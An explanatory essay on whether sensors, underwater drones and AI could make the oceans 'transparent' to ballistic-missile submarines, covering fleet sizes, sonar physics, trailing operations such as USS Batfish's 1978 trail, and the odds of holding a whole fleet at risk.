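# Whether the oceans will become transparent to ballistic-missile submarines

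## What ballistic-missile submarines are for and how they are hunted

A ballistic-missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles on hidden patrols. Six states operate SSBNs, a practice that *The Future of the Undersea Deterrent* (Medcalf, Mansted et al., 2020) dates to the 1960s. For most of that time, governments have assumed in their planning that no adversary can find all of a state's boats at once. Since about 2015, a number of analysts have argued that better sensors, cheap underwater drones and artificial intelligence will make this assumption false within decades, a change usually described as the oceans becoming "transparent". Other analysts argue that physics and geography make this impossible.

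### Why states put nuclear missiles at sea

The purpose of ballistic-missile submarines is a second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to fire them early. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain that one incoming missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten fixed silos, so leaders in a crisis may feel pressure to launch before the warheads land. A submarine that the attacker cannot locate removes much of that pressure, because its government can wait until after the attack and still retaliate.

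France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all made this argument when they first sent nuclear missiles to sea. Kristensen and Korda also point out a weakness in it. A missile fired from a submarine close to another state's coast can hit targets there much sooner than one fired from a distant continent, so the submarine can look like a first-strike weapon to people living nearby.

Deterrence requires more than submarines that can survive. According to Stefanick (2025) in *Undersea nuclear forces*, a substantial number must also keep operating through a crisis or war and be able to receive launch orders, and the adversary must believe that these conditions hold. The adversary's belief matters for the transparency debate because a state could lose some of its deterrent without losing a boat if its adversary came to think, rightly or wrongly, that it could find the submarines.

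An SSBN relies on concealment for protection much more than on its hull. A torpedo can sink a boat whose position the attacker knows, and Stefanick assumes that satellites can detect any submarine that is in port, under repair or on the surface. The boat starts to become safe when it dives and the area in which it might be begins to grow. The possible size of that area depends heavily on the range of the boat's missiles. The American Trident missile flies more than 12,000 kilometres, so a US boat can threaten its targets from a large part of the Atlantic or the Pacific. India's first SSBN carries a missile with a range of about 700 kilometres. However quiet that boat is, it has to come within that distance of its target to be of any use, which leaves it a fairly narrow belt of sea to hide in. India is testing a replacement missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, which is five times as far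 and would give the boat up to twenty-five times the area, before subtracting land.

### The fleets and how many boats are at sea

Kristensen and Korda's counts for 2026 add up to 44 SSBNs. The number at sea is much less certain than the number in service, because most governments do not publish how many they have at sea.

| State | SSBNs in service | Rough number at sea at one time |
|---|---|---|
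| United States | 14 | 8 to 10 |
| Russia | 13 | no firm public estimate; 9 to 11 are fit for service |
| China | 6 | about 1 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 1 |
| France | 4 | at least 1, by long-standing practice |
| India | 3 | 0 or 1 |

The American figure is the best documented. In *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight to ten boats are at sea at any given time, with four or five on "hard alert" in their assigned patrol areas and the others able to reach full alert within hours or days. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* gives the same range, though it may well rest on the same estimate. Patrol counts provide a rough check. The US Navy has recently carried out 30 to 36 patrols a year, lasting 77 days on average, which works out to between 6.3 and 7.6 boats on patrol on an average day. This is a little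 below eight to ten, presumably because some time at sea, such as trials and training, does not count as patrol.

For Russia, one can only set an upper limit on the number of ballistic-missile submarines at sea. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists five older Delta IV boats, of which three or four are normally operational, and eight newer Borei boats, of which one or two are normally in maintenance. So nine to eleven could sail, but these figures don't show how many do.

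The smaller fleets have few boats to spare. The United Kingdom keeps one of its four boats on patrol at all times, and delays in maintaining the others have lengthened patrols from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to a reported 150 to 200 days recently. China patrols almost continuously, and India has probably begun occasional patrols with a single boat. Excluding Russia, between 11 and 14 SSBNs are at sea on a typical day, most of them American.

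The table does not include the three other nuclear-armed states, none of which has an SSBN in service. Israel has diesel-electric submarines that may carry nuclear cruise missiles, Pakistan is still developing a sea-launched cruise missile, and North Korea has flight-tested submarine-launched ballistic missiles but probably has none in operation.

### Open ocean and bastions

US boats patrol the open Atlantic and Pacific, mostly alone. According to Stefanick, they are extremely hard to detect and have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. The American approach is to make the first step of a search impractical, so that an adversary would rarely get as far as trying to follow a boat. It also saves money, since the US Navy does not have to assign other ships and aircraft to guard its SSBNs.

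Russia and China instead keep their SSBNs mostly in bastions, which are sea areas near home where a navy protects its SSBNs with its other forces. They do this because their boats are noisier targets for American submarines and their bases lie close to US allies, who can watch the boats leave. Russia's bastions are probably the Barents and Kara Seas in the Arctic, and the Sea of Okhotsk with the neighbouring waters off Kamchatka in the Pacific. China's boats probably use the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, and perhaps parts of the East China Sea and the very shallow Bohai Gulf. Bastions offer much less room to hide than the open ocean. The Sea of Okhotsk, for example, covers roughly 1.6 million square kilometres.

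Stefanick notes that a navy can mix the two patterns as a crisis develops, and boats sometimes have to leave their bastions. In September 2025 Japan's navy sighted a Borei-class boat in the La Perouse Strait, between Japan and Russia's Sakhalin, the first it had seen there.

Strategic anti-submarine warfare means finding, tracking and, if ordered, sinking an adversary's SSBNs. Most anti-submarine work aims only to keep submarines away from one's own ships. A navy protecting a convoy can succeed by driving a submarine off or making it keep its distance, but neither would prevent an SSBN from retaliating.

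The most dangerous hunter of Russian and Chinese SSBNs is the American attack submarine (SSN), a nuclear-powered boat built to hunt ships and other submarines. Stefanick counts 96 SSNs in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, but only 50 in the whole US Navy in 2022. In a war, they would also be needed for many other missions.

### Signatures, sonar and false alarms

A signature is any physical trace by which someone can notice a submarine. Six come up in the debate:

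- sound, from the boat's machinery and propeller;
- echo, when someone sends out a pulse of sound and the hull reflects it;
- magnetism, because a steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field;
- gravity, because the boat's mass is spread differently from that of the water it displaces;
- wake, the disturbed water that a moving boat leaves behind and above it;
- light, either a laser beam that the hull reflects or the glow of plankton that the boat stirs up.

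Sound dominates for a simple reason. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves within a short distance, but it carries sound a long way.

Passive sonar means listening for the sound a submarine makes. A row of underwater microphones picks up the faint hum of pumps, gears and propeller, and the operator works out the sound's direction, or bearing, by comparing when it reaches each microphone. A single bearing doesn't give the distance, so to locate the submarine the listener has to manoeuvre and take more bearings, or combine them with bearings from another array. The target cannot detect that it is being tracked this way, and Stefanick considers passive sonar on a very quiet attack submarine the most immediate threat to an SSBN.

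The standard defence is to make less noise. Designers mount machinery so that its vibration does not reach the outer hull, and they shape propellers to run quietly. The next American class, the Columbia, will turn its propeller with an electric motor instead of mechanical gears, and Kristensen and colleagues expect it to be significantly quieter than the present Ohio class. Gossrow reports in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (2026) that the first boat is back on schedule for delivery in 2028. So far, quieting has outpaced improvements in detection. Stefanick judges that passive detection ranges are shrinking for all submarines despite better sonar and processing, and observes that nuclear submarines are now so hard for one another to detect that they occasionally collide.

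Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo. It can detect even a silent submarine, so navies have relied on it more as submarines have grown quieter. It also gives the distance directly. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so an echo that returns after 20 seconds comes from something 15 kilometres away. But every submarine in the area can hear the pulse and know that someone is searching, often well before the searcher can pick up an echo, because the sound weakens on the way out and again on the way back. The seabed, the surface and shoals of fish also return echoes, and submarines have coatings that absorb part of the pulse.

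Either way, the operator has to pick out the signal, which is the sound that comes from the submarine, from background noise. The noise is all the other sound the sonar receives, including waves, rain, merchant ships, whales and the sonar's own platform. Both signal and noise fluctuate from minute to minute, so no clean line separates them, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the system reports a submarine. A low threshold catches quiet submarines but also produces many false alarms, which are reports of submarines that are not there. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also reduces detections, which are correct decisions that a submarine is within a sensor's reach at a given moment.

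False alarms can decide whether a search over a large area works at all. Suppose each of 1,000 sensors in a network decides once a minute whether a submarine is near, and each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of being a false alarm. The network makes 1.44 million decisions a day and so produces 144 false alarms a day. An aircraft, a ship or a second sensor has to check every one of them, while any real submarine keeps moving. Better algorithms can give more detections for the same number of false alarms, but they cannot remove the trade-off between the two. Stefanick argues that for this reason signal processing cannot in general make up fully for a quieter target and a noisier sea. An adversary can also make the search harder with jamming and with decoys that imitate a submarine.

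### What "transparent" could mean

People who say that the oceans will become transparent may mean that someone will be able to track all SSBNs, everywhere, all the time (the strong form of the claim), or only that someone will be able to detect or track some SSBNs, in some waters, some of the time (the weak form).

Only the strong form would upset nuclear deterrence between large powers. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, considers whether new technology could expose SSBNs to a disarming strike, an attack that removes the victim's ability to retaliate, and thinks this highly unlikely in the coming decades. Such a strike against the United States would have almost no room for error. An attacker who found and sank eight of nine American SSBNs would still face the ninth, and each carries about 90 warheads on average.

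The weak form is already true to some extent. American attack submarines were far superior to Soviet SSBNs in the Cold War, and Russian and Chinese boats are still at risk of detection when they leave port. A news report that a submarine was detected in a strait therefore does little to support the strong form, because such detections have happened for decades. The question is how many boats the weak form can extend to, in which seas, and for how long at a time.

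The danger to submarines and the consequences of losing them differ between states, so a general answer about "the oceans" would be incomplete. The United Kingdom has one boat at sea and no nuclear weapons outside its submarines, so a single successful hunt could eliminate its patrolling force, though that boat has a whole ocean to hide in. China also has about one boat at sea, in more confined waters, but only 72 of its roughly 620 warheads are assigned to submarines, so it could still retaliate with many others.

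Whether the oceans will become transparent depends first on how hard it is to go from detecting one submarine to being able to destroy all of them on command. It also depends on how far sonar reaches, how many sensors an ocean would need, and how much machine learning adds. Other methods need the same scrutiny, including magnetic, gravity and quantum sensors and whatever aircraft and satellites can detect from above. So do straits and shallow seas, where detection should be easiest. Predictions from the Cold War and since 2015 are also relevant, but secrecy makes them harder to assess, because a navy with a breakthrough might announce it, exaggerate it or hide it. Governments are still buying submarines, including the attack submarines that Australia plans to acquire under its AUKUS pact with Britain and the United States, but it is unclear how much their spending proves. The last questions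 are which signs would show that submarines are becoming detectable, and what evidence would settle the dispute.

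## From one detection to holding every submarine at risk

An attacker holds a submarine at risk when it knows the submarine's position well enough, and for long enough, to destroy it on order. A single detection falls far short of that. For a disarming strike, the attacker needs a usable position for every SSBN at sea at the same time.

### The steps of an attack

Starting from nothing, an attacker has to complete six steps, and it can lose the boat at any of them.

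1. **Search.** A sensor and the submarine have to come within range of each other. The boat keeps moving and may wander into water that the searcher has already covered, so even a full sweep of an area can miss it.
2. **Detection.** An operator or a program has to pick out the boat's sound without raising too many false alarms.
3. **Location.** The contact has to become a position. With passive sonar, the first estimate may be no better than a long strip of sea in one direction.
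4. **Identification.** The sound may come from an attack submarine or a decoy. Stefanick points out that a defender can make a decoy by playing a recording of a real SSBN in a loop. Shallow water also filters out the high frequencies that would help a distant listener tell the two apart.
5. **Tracking or trailing.** Tracking means keeping a running estimate of the boat's position from repeated detections, and trailing means following it closely with another vessel. A storm or a long gap between contacts can break either.
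6. **Attack.** Orders have to reach every weapon, and the weapons have to hit within a short period. Otherwise the surviving boats may learn of the attack and fire.

Even if the attacker succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, its chance of completing all six against one boat is only 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the steps are not really independent. A noisy boat is easier both to detect and to follow.

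### How quickly a contact goes out of date

Suppose an aircraft finds an SSBN's exact position and then loses contact. At 5 knots (9.3 kilometres an hour), the boat can be up to 56 kilometres away six hours later. It could then be anywhere in a circle of about 9,700 square kilometres (π × 55.6²), called the area of uncertainty.

The area that could contain the submarine grows with the square of the time since detection. It is about 270 square kilometres after one hour, 155,000 after a day and 1.4 million after three days, which is nearly the size of the Sea of Okhotsk. Doubling the boat's speed quadruples each figure, though a faster boat is also noisier.

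These figures are upper limits, because a crew that does not know it has been found will probably carry on with its patrol, and a searcher who knows the boat's last course can search along that course first. The searcher still has to be quick. Six hours after the contact, the circle is growing by about 3,200 square kilometres an hour. An attack submarine that moves at 10 kilometres an hour and can hear the boat up to 10 kilometres away on either side, as Stefanick assumes in one example, searches 200 square kilometres an hour. It would take 16 such submarines to keep pace with the growth. Aircraft are faster, but they have to arrive in time and be able to operate over that water.

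### Following a boat by sound alone

Following the boat closely avoids this problem, but it is difficult with passive sonar because a bearing alone does not give the distance. Loudness does not give it either, since a quiet boat nearby can sound like a loud one far away.

A stationary listener can't work out a submarine's distance from the way its bearing changes. A submarine 10 kilometres to the north, heading east at 5 knots, would be on the same bearing at every moment as one 20 kilometres to the north, heading east at 10 knots. To tell which one is there, the listener has to move. If it moves one kilometre sideways, the bearing shifts by about 6 degrees for the nearer submarine and about 3 for the farther one.

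A submarine trailing another by bearings alone has to manoeuvre to and fro while keeping up, so it covers more distance than its target and has to go faster. Going faster makes it louder and its sonar less effective. Stefanick concludes that covert trailing works when the trailer can outpace its target and stay quiet, as American boats could against Soviet ones. Without that advantage, he does not consider trailing by bearings alone reliable over long periods. Two listeners far apart could cross their bearings and get a position at once, but they would have to keep exchanging messages, which the target might hear.

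The trailed boat also chooses the route, so its captain can lead a pursuer past sensors his own navy has laid, even without knowing whether anyone is following. Analysts at the CIA and elsewhere called this "delousing" during the Cold War. The defenders need to do little searching, because a pursuer has to be close behind the boat. Once they have found the pursuer, they can track it, harass it or, in a war, sink it. According to a 1972 CIA assessment that Stefanick cites, the Soviet Navy probably thought trailing Western SSBNs was unworkable partly because it expected Western navies to delouse them thoroughly.

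### False contacts and false tracks

If nothing can follow the boat closely, the attacker has to build a track from scattered contacts. Each contact report contains a time, an estimated position and an area of uncertainty. A tracking program then links the reports that a single moving submarine could have produced, but these can include false alarms.

The number of false alarms that fit a boat's possible movements depends heavily on the gap between true contacts. The network in the earlier example produces 144 false alarms a day. If these are spread evenly over the Sea of Okhotsk and a boat moving at up to 5 knots goes unheard for six hours, there is about a 7 per cent chance that a false alarm will occur at a place and time the boat could have reached. If the boat goes unheard for 24 hours, there will be four or five such false alarms on average. Quadrupling the gap produces 64 times as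 many because the boat can reach 16 times the area and false alarms have four times as long to occur.

Each false contact suggests a different route that the boat might have taken, and each route can pick up further false contacts. Stefanick warns that false tracks multiply quickly and look just like true ones. In theory, a tracking program can fail completely above a certain density of false alarms, even with unlimited computing power. That density depends on the sensors, the sea and the target, so there is no general figure.

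More frequent detections help, as do sensors that fail for different reasons and good intelligence about how many submarines are at sea. Combining the raw data from many sensors before deciding whether a submarine is present also helps. This works better for weak signals, but the sensors have to send far more data over links that an adversary can jam or cut.

### From one boat to a whole fleet

An attacker with a very good chance of holding one submarine at risk can have only a modest chance of holding a whole fleet at risk. If the probability is 0.9 for each of ten boats, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of holding all ten at risk is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent.

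| Chance of holding each boat | Chance of holding all, 1 boat at sea | 5 boats at sea | 10 boats at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The United States has eight to ten boats at sea, which puts it near the right-hand column. The United Kingdom has one, which puts it in the column where the fleet gives no extra protection.

Stefanick works through a case in which ten American attack submarines search for five SSBNs. Each SSBN is in a separate patrol area whose boundaries the Americans already know, and nobody interferes with the search. After about 180 days the Americans have a 95 per cent chance of having found any particular boat, but only a 77 per cent chance of having found all five. After 60 days the chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent. These figures count a boat as found once it is detected, but the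 searchers would still have to follow it until they had found the others.

The independence assumption matters a great deal and is probably wrong. Boats of one class share a design, a navy uses the same procedures on all of them, and the hunters rely on shared communications. Suppose the attacker holds each boat with a probability of 0.99 on half of all days, when conditions are good, and 0.81 on the other half, when they are bad. The average is still 0.9, but successes now cluster on good days and failures on bad ones. As a result, the chance of holding all ten boats on a random day rises from 35 to 51 per cent, and the chance that three or more escape rises from 7 to 15 per cent.

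An attacker that could recognise the good days would do better still, because it could wait for one, and its chance of holding all ten boats would then be 90 per cent in this example. A spy who supplied the patrol routes of a whole fleet, or a design fault that made every boat of a class audible, could therefore be more dangerous than a general improvement in sonar. The attacker would still have to know that its information was right. If one of the ten tracks belonged to a decoy, the attacker might wrongly believe that it held the whole fleet.

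### How the US Navy trailed Soviet boats

During the Cold War, American attack submarines followed Soviet SSBNs on patrol, sometimes for weeks. This is the one well-documented case of a navy repeatedly turning detections into long trails.

The best-known trail began on 17 March 1978. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Ten Years Ago, This Would Have Gotten Someone Into Trouble* (2009) reproduces an interview in which Thomas Evans, who commanded USS Batfish, describes it. Batfish had left South Carolina on 2 March and waited in the Norwegian Sea for the next Soviet SSBN to come out of the Barents Sea. It picked up a Yankee-class boat, followed it into the Atlantic towards the American east coast, and stayed with it until it headed home.

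Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* says the trail lasted 50 days. Batfish travelled 10,369 miles, 17 per cent further than the 8,871 miles covered by the Yankee it was following, and as far as anyone knows the Soviet crew never noticed. Evans describes the aim as staying close enough to hear the target's machinery but far enough away not to be heard.

About two days into the trail, Batfish lost the Yankee in a severe storm, and the navy sent a patrol aircraft from Iceland to help look for it. Batfish did not regain firm contact until 21 March. The Soviet crew made the Yankee easier to follow by using active sonar often and coming to periscope depth on a regular schedule. Evans expected that Soviet boats would have changed their tactics in a war.

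Batfish had help narrowing its search. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes the network that supported such operations by the 1980s. Satellites showed when Soviet SSBNs left port and returned. While the submarines were at sea, most of the information came from seabed microphones and ships towing long sonar arrays. Intelligence centres combined all this information for the fleet.

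Ford and Rosenberg quote the boldest claim for this system, from Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet. He recalled that his intelligence officer could identify individual Soviet submarines by hull number, so the fleet could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". If they were at sea, he said, an American attack submarine was trailing them. Jeremiah felt he could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet SSBN force at very short notice in almost any circumstances.

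If this is accurate, the US Navy came close to holding a whole regional fleet at risk. But this is a commander's recollection of his own command, from an interview in 2000, and "something quite serious" is not the same as destroying every boat. The Nautilus Institute's *Off the beach underwater warfare in the 21st century* goes further and describes trailing a boat from international waters until its return as normal practice. Some Soviet SSBNs still reached the Atlantic or the Pacific undetected, and in October 1986 USS Augusta was trailing one Soviet submarine when it reportedly collided with another, an SSBN that Augusta's crew had not heard.

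Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue from this history that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their research but expects critics to object to its frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have" to describe intelligence capabilities. The evidence supports Long and Green's main point, that the United States tracked submarines much better than outsiders believed. But nobody ever tried to sink every Soviet SSBN at sea on a given day, and the evidence does not show that the navy could have done it.

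Stefanick thinks it very unlikely that the United States will regain such an advantage over Russia or China, chiefly because their boats have become quieter. In 2021 an American general told Congress that Russia's Severodvinsk attack submarine was nearly as quiet as American ones. US naval intelligence rated the Borei-class SSBN only marginally noisier than the Severodvinsk in 2009, but the first Borei had not yet entered service, so the rating was partly a forecast.

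The evidence on China is less clear. US naval intelligence judged in 2009 that China's Jin-class SSBN was easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, while a Chinese source claimed that it was about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese SSBNs were not loud enough for the navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis began. Some trailing may still be possible, but the US has probably lost the large advantage that Batfish had.

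### Whether underwater drones could do the trailing

Uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs), or underwater drones, could in principle replace attack submarines. They may cost much less, so a navy could buy many. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, argues that the United States should assume that drones will eventually be able to track its SSBNs. She writes that small, slow drones are hard for a submarine to hear, and that a submarine searching for them with active sonar gives away its position. She also expects drone designers to be able to respond to countermeasures faster than the builders of crewed submarines can.

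Limited endurance is a serious obstacle to following submarines with drones. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy, whose work Stefanick reports, calculated that a large American drone with an improved hydrogen and oxygen power source could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 5 knots, which would take 12 or 13 days, but only 560 kilometres at 10 knots. An SSBN at a steady 5 knots would cover about 17,000 kilometres over an average American patrol of 77 days. Following it would take at least seven such drones in succession, not counting any manoeuvring to work out its distance. An SSBN that ran at 10 knots for 30 hours could exhaust a fully fuelled drone.

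There are ways to get more power, but they have other drawbacks. Diesel engines give long range but are noisy. A larger hull has room for more fuel and for better insulation between the machinery and the sonar, but it also has more drag. A small nuclear reactor would solve the endurance problem, and Russia is developing a nuclear-powered underwater drone, the Poseidon, to carry a nuclear warhead. But Stefanick expects a reactor-powered trailer to need as much quieting as a modern submarine and to cost nearly as much.

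Drones trailing a submarine in relay also have to hand it over at places nobody can predict. Stefanick assumes a trailing drone can call for a replacement from up to 10 kilometres away, which is generous if the SSBN must not hear the call. To have a replacement within reach anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, the attacker would need one drone for every 100 square kilometres, or about 100,000 drones, plus others in transit and under repair.

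That total depends almost entirely on the range of the call. At 100 kilometres, it would fall to about 1,000. Baker suggests ways to extend the range, such as having the drone surface to send a message or use underwater data stations. But with drones 100 kilometres apart, the nearest replacement could be 70 kilometres away, and at 5 knots it would take more than seven hours to reach the SSBN's last known position. If the SSBN was moving away at the same speed, the replacement would never catch up. Better communication therefore helps only if the drones are also fast, and a fast drone uses up its fuel sooner and makes more noise. Baker acknowledges that power, sonar and data links all need to improve, but doesn't estimate by how much.

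Current programmes are far from producing a fleet of drones that could trail submarines. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, November 2026) reported that Boeing's Orca, an extra-large drone for the US Navy, was around five years late. Manta Ray, a long-range drone that Northrop Grumman is designing for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was about a decade from operational use. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor that the United States had no major operational programme for large underwater drones, but that this could change quickly. The Pentagon had chosen Anduril in March to build another extra-large model. China paraded two extra-large types in September 2025, but Jones says there is no real way of knowing whether they are operational.

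A drone trailing a submarine needs endurance, speed, quiet and communication all at once, and improving one of these usually worsens another. This trade-off is stronger evidence against trailing submarines with drones than the delays in American programmes, which do not prove it impossible. Drones look more useful for shorter tasks, such as watching a port exit until an attack submarine can take over.

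### Trailing from port and settling for most of the boats

The attacker's best case is to have an attack submarine waiting when an SSBN leaves port. The attacker then does not have to search the ocean or a growing circle of possible positions, and can be fairly certain of the boat's identity. Stefanick accepts that this greatly increases the attacker's confidence, and considers continuous trailing from peacetime onwards the most plausible way to threaten SSBNs in a long war. Fanell drew the same conclusion about China, arguing that the navy should follow each Chinese boat every time it sailed because it could not count on finding them in a crisis.

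The navy may be able to trail every Chinese missile submarine while only about one is at sea. That becomes much harder if China sends out five at once in a crisis, since an attack submarine would have to be in place for each. If the navy needed three attack submarines to keep one on each trail, allowing for transit and maintenance, trailing ten boats would take 30 of its roughly 50. The defender also knows to look for the trailing submarines around its own ports, and can concentrate sensors and patrols there. Stefanick reports that the Soviet Navy was already preparing in the 1970s to confront Western submarines on the routes to the open sea.

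An attacker might avoid having to trail a submarine by attaching a tracking device to its hull while the boat is in port. The device would have to signal the boat's position strongly enough for the attacker to receive it, so the defender could probably detect the signal too. Divers or robots can also inspect the hull before the boat sails.

Finally, an attacker may not need to hold every boat at risk. Ford and Rosenberg describe one aim of American naval strategy in the 1980s as destroying as many Soviet SSBNs as possible, to reduce the number of warheads that could reach the United States. With a 0.9 chance of holding each of ten boats at risk, an attacker has only a 35 per cent chance of holding all ten, but a 93 per cent chance of holding at least eight.

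A government that already believed nuclear war was unavoidable might think it worthwhile to sink most of an enemy's missile submarines. For a government deciding whether to start a war, the one or two surviving boats would matter more, because they could retaliate. But the ability to sink most of a fleet could still make a crisis more dangerous. Ford and Rosenberg note that critics of the 1980s strategy feared Soviet leaders might fire their submarine missiles early because they expected to lose them.

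## Estimating how far sonar hears and how many sensors an ocean needs

Every step of an attack on an SSBN depends on getting a sensor close enough to hear the boat. The detection range can be a few hundred metres or a thousand kilometres, depending on how loud the boat is and how well the water carries its sound. This range and the size of the patrol area largely determine how many sensors an attacker would need.

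### The passive sonar equation

Acousticians measure sound in decibels (dB), a scale on which every additional 10 dB means ten times the intensity. A sound 30 dB louder than another is therefore a thousand times as intense. Because the scale turns multiplication into addition, anyone can estimate a sonar's reach by adding and subtracting a few numbers. Miasnikov (1994), in *Can Russian Strategic Submarines Survive at Sea?*, uses five:

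- source level (SL), the intensity of the submarine's sound one metre from the boat;
- transmission loss (TL), the intensity that the sound loses on its way to the listener;
- noise level (NL), the background noise where the listener is;
- array gain (AG), the advantage that a row of microphones has over a single one in separating the signal from the noise;
- detection threshold (DT), the amount by which the signal must exceed the noise to give the chosen rates of detections and false alarms.

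The sonar detects the boat if SL − TL − NL + AG is at least as large as DT. The largest transmission loss (TL) at which it can still detect the boat is therefore SL − NL + AG − DT.

If a submarine has a source level of 110 dB, the sea has 65 dB of noise, and the sonar has 20 dB of array gain and a threshold of 5 dB, the tolerable loss is 110 − 65 + 20 − 5 = 60 dB. Sound that spreads equally in all directions loses 20 × log₁₀(R) dB over R metres because its energy is spread over a growing sphere. The loss reaches 60 dB at 1,000 metres, so the sonar can detect this submarine up to 1 kilometre away. If the submarine were 30 dB louder, the tolerable loss would be 90 dB and the range about 32 kilometres.

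The noise levels of real submarines are secret. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2024) collect public estimates in *Climate Change and Military Power* but warn that they may not be accurate. The last column of the table below applies the same background noise, gain and threshold to each estimate.

| Submarines | Estimated source level | Range in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear, 1970s and early 1980s | 150–170 dB | 100–1,000 km |
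| Soviet nuclear, later 1980s | 110–130 dB | 1–10 km |
| Chinese nuclear, recent | 110–120 dB | 1–3 km |
| Russian nuclear, 2010s | about 110 dB | 1 km |
| American nuclear, 2010s | about 95 dB | 180 m |

An SSBN is about 170 metres long, so by these estimates a listener would have to come within roughly one boat length of an American submarine to hear it. The absolute ranges are not very reliable, because a different sonar or a calmer sea would change all of them. The differences between the rows are more informative. If the estimates are roughly right, Soviet boats of the 1970s were at least 55 dB louder than American boats of the 2010s, which means their sound was more than 300,000 times as intense.

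The other terms matter as much as the source level. Stefanick reports that background noise in the deep central part of the South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. That is 20 dB, enough to cut a detection range from 10 kilometres to 1 kilometre if the sound spreads spherically.

Array gain is the term a navy can most easily improve by spending money. In the ideal case, 100 microphones give 20 dB of gain. Hearing the same boat from ten times as far away takes another 20 dB, for a total of 10,000 microphones. Real arrays gain less because the ocean distorts sound as it travels, so the sound reaching one end of a very long array no longer matches the sound reaching the other. Long arrays also need a long vehicle to carry them or careful manoeuvring to tow them. Better algorithms and, up to a point, listening for longer also help.

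A sonar's "range" is usually defined as the distance at which the chance of detection falls to 50 per cent, so a sonar may detect a submarine beyond its range or miss one within it. Gilli and colleagues note that under some conditions a change of only a few decibels can reduce the chance of detection from 90 to 50 per cent, or halve the range.

### Why some sounds cross an ocean

Spherical spreading is a good rule for the first kilometre or so. Beyond that, sound rarely travels in straight lines, because it bends towards the layer of water where it travels slowest. Its speed depends on the water's temperature, saltiness and pressure, and varies by only a few per cent, but this is enough to have a large effect on its path.

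In much of the ocean the water gets colder with depth, which slows sound down. Further down, the rising pressure speeds it up again. Sound is slowest in a layer in between, which Miasnikov puts at a depth of one to four kilometres in the open ocean. Sound that leaves this layer at a shallow angle, upwards or downwards, bends back into it. This "deep sound channel" traps the sound, so it spreads only sideways, like a ripple on a pond. It then loses 10 dB instead of 20 when it travels ten times as far.

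Suppose that sound spreads spherically for the first kilometre, after which a sound channel confines it to spreading sideways. A sonar that can tolerate a loss of 90 dB then has a range of 1,000 kilometres, instead of the 32 it would have if the sound kept spreading spherically. But a sonar that can tolerate only 60 dB still has a range of 1 kilometre, because the submarine's sound fades into the background noise before the channel can help. Sound channels therefore made loud Soviet submarines audible across ocean basins but do very little to expose quiet ones. For the same reason, the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban can listen for nuclear explosions, which are far louder than any submarine, throughout the world's oceans with only 11 underwater sound stations, compared with 170 seismic stations for the ground.

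Sound from a boat near the surface can also bend down into deep water, turn, and come back up tens of kilometres away, where it focuses in a ring called a convergence zone. Miasnikov gives the gain in such a zone as 5 to 20 dB. At 60 kilometres the spherical loss is about 96 dB, so the focusing would reduce it to between 76 and 91 dB. The 140 dB boat from the first example, which can tolerate 90 dB of loss, would be audible in nearly every such zone, but the 110 dB boat would be at least 16 dB too quiet.

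Hardly any sound enters the shadows between the zones, and a submarine captain can look for one to hide in. On summer afternoons in some areas, for example, the sun warms the surface water, which bends a ship's sonar pulse downwards so that it passes beneath a submarine it would have found in the morning.

### Quieter boats and shorter ranges

Miasnikov gives source levels of 120 to 140 dB for Second World War submarines moving at 6 to 10 knots. He had no measurements for modern SSBNs, so he modelled three cases at 30 hertz: a "noisy" boat at 140 dB, a "quiet" one at 120 dB and a "very quiet" one at 100 dB. In the example above, these would be audible at 32 kilometres, 3.2 kilometres and 320 metres respectively.

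A submarine is usually easiest to detect by a steady tone from a pump, shaft or other rotating machinery. A sonar can examine a band less than one hertz wide around the tone and ignore the noise at every other frequency. Engineers have therefore worked hardest on removing these tones, with most success at high frequencies, where vibration is easier to keep from reaching the hull. In *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Miasnikov says that attack submarines from the third generation onwards have no sharp tones above 200 hertz.

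He concluded in 1994 that American submarines could not plausibly trail Russian SSBNs day after day in the Barents Sea, in the Sea of Okhotsk or at the edges of the Arctic ice, provided Russia used advanced silencing and maintained its boats properly. Maintenance matters because machinery goes out of balance as it wears, which can make a boat much easier to hear than when it left the shipyard.

The British HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant, both SSBNs, collided under water in the Atlantic in 2009, which gives some idea of how short detection ranges have become. Either crew would have had plenty of time to turn if it had heard the other boat several kilometres away. The accident is good evidence that two modern boats can come very close without noticing each other. It is weaker evidence about the best sonar any navy has, because neither boat was hunting, and a dedicated attack submarine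 with a better array might have heard more.

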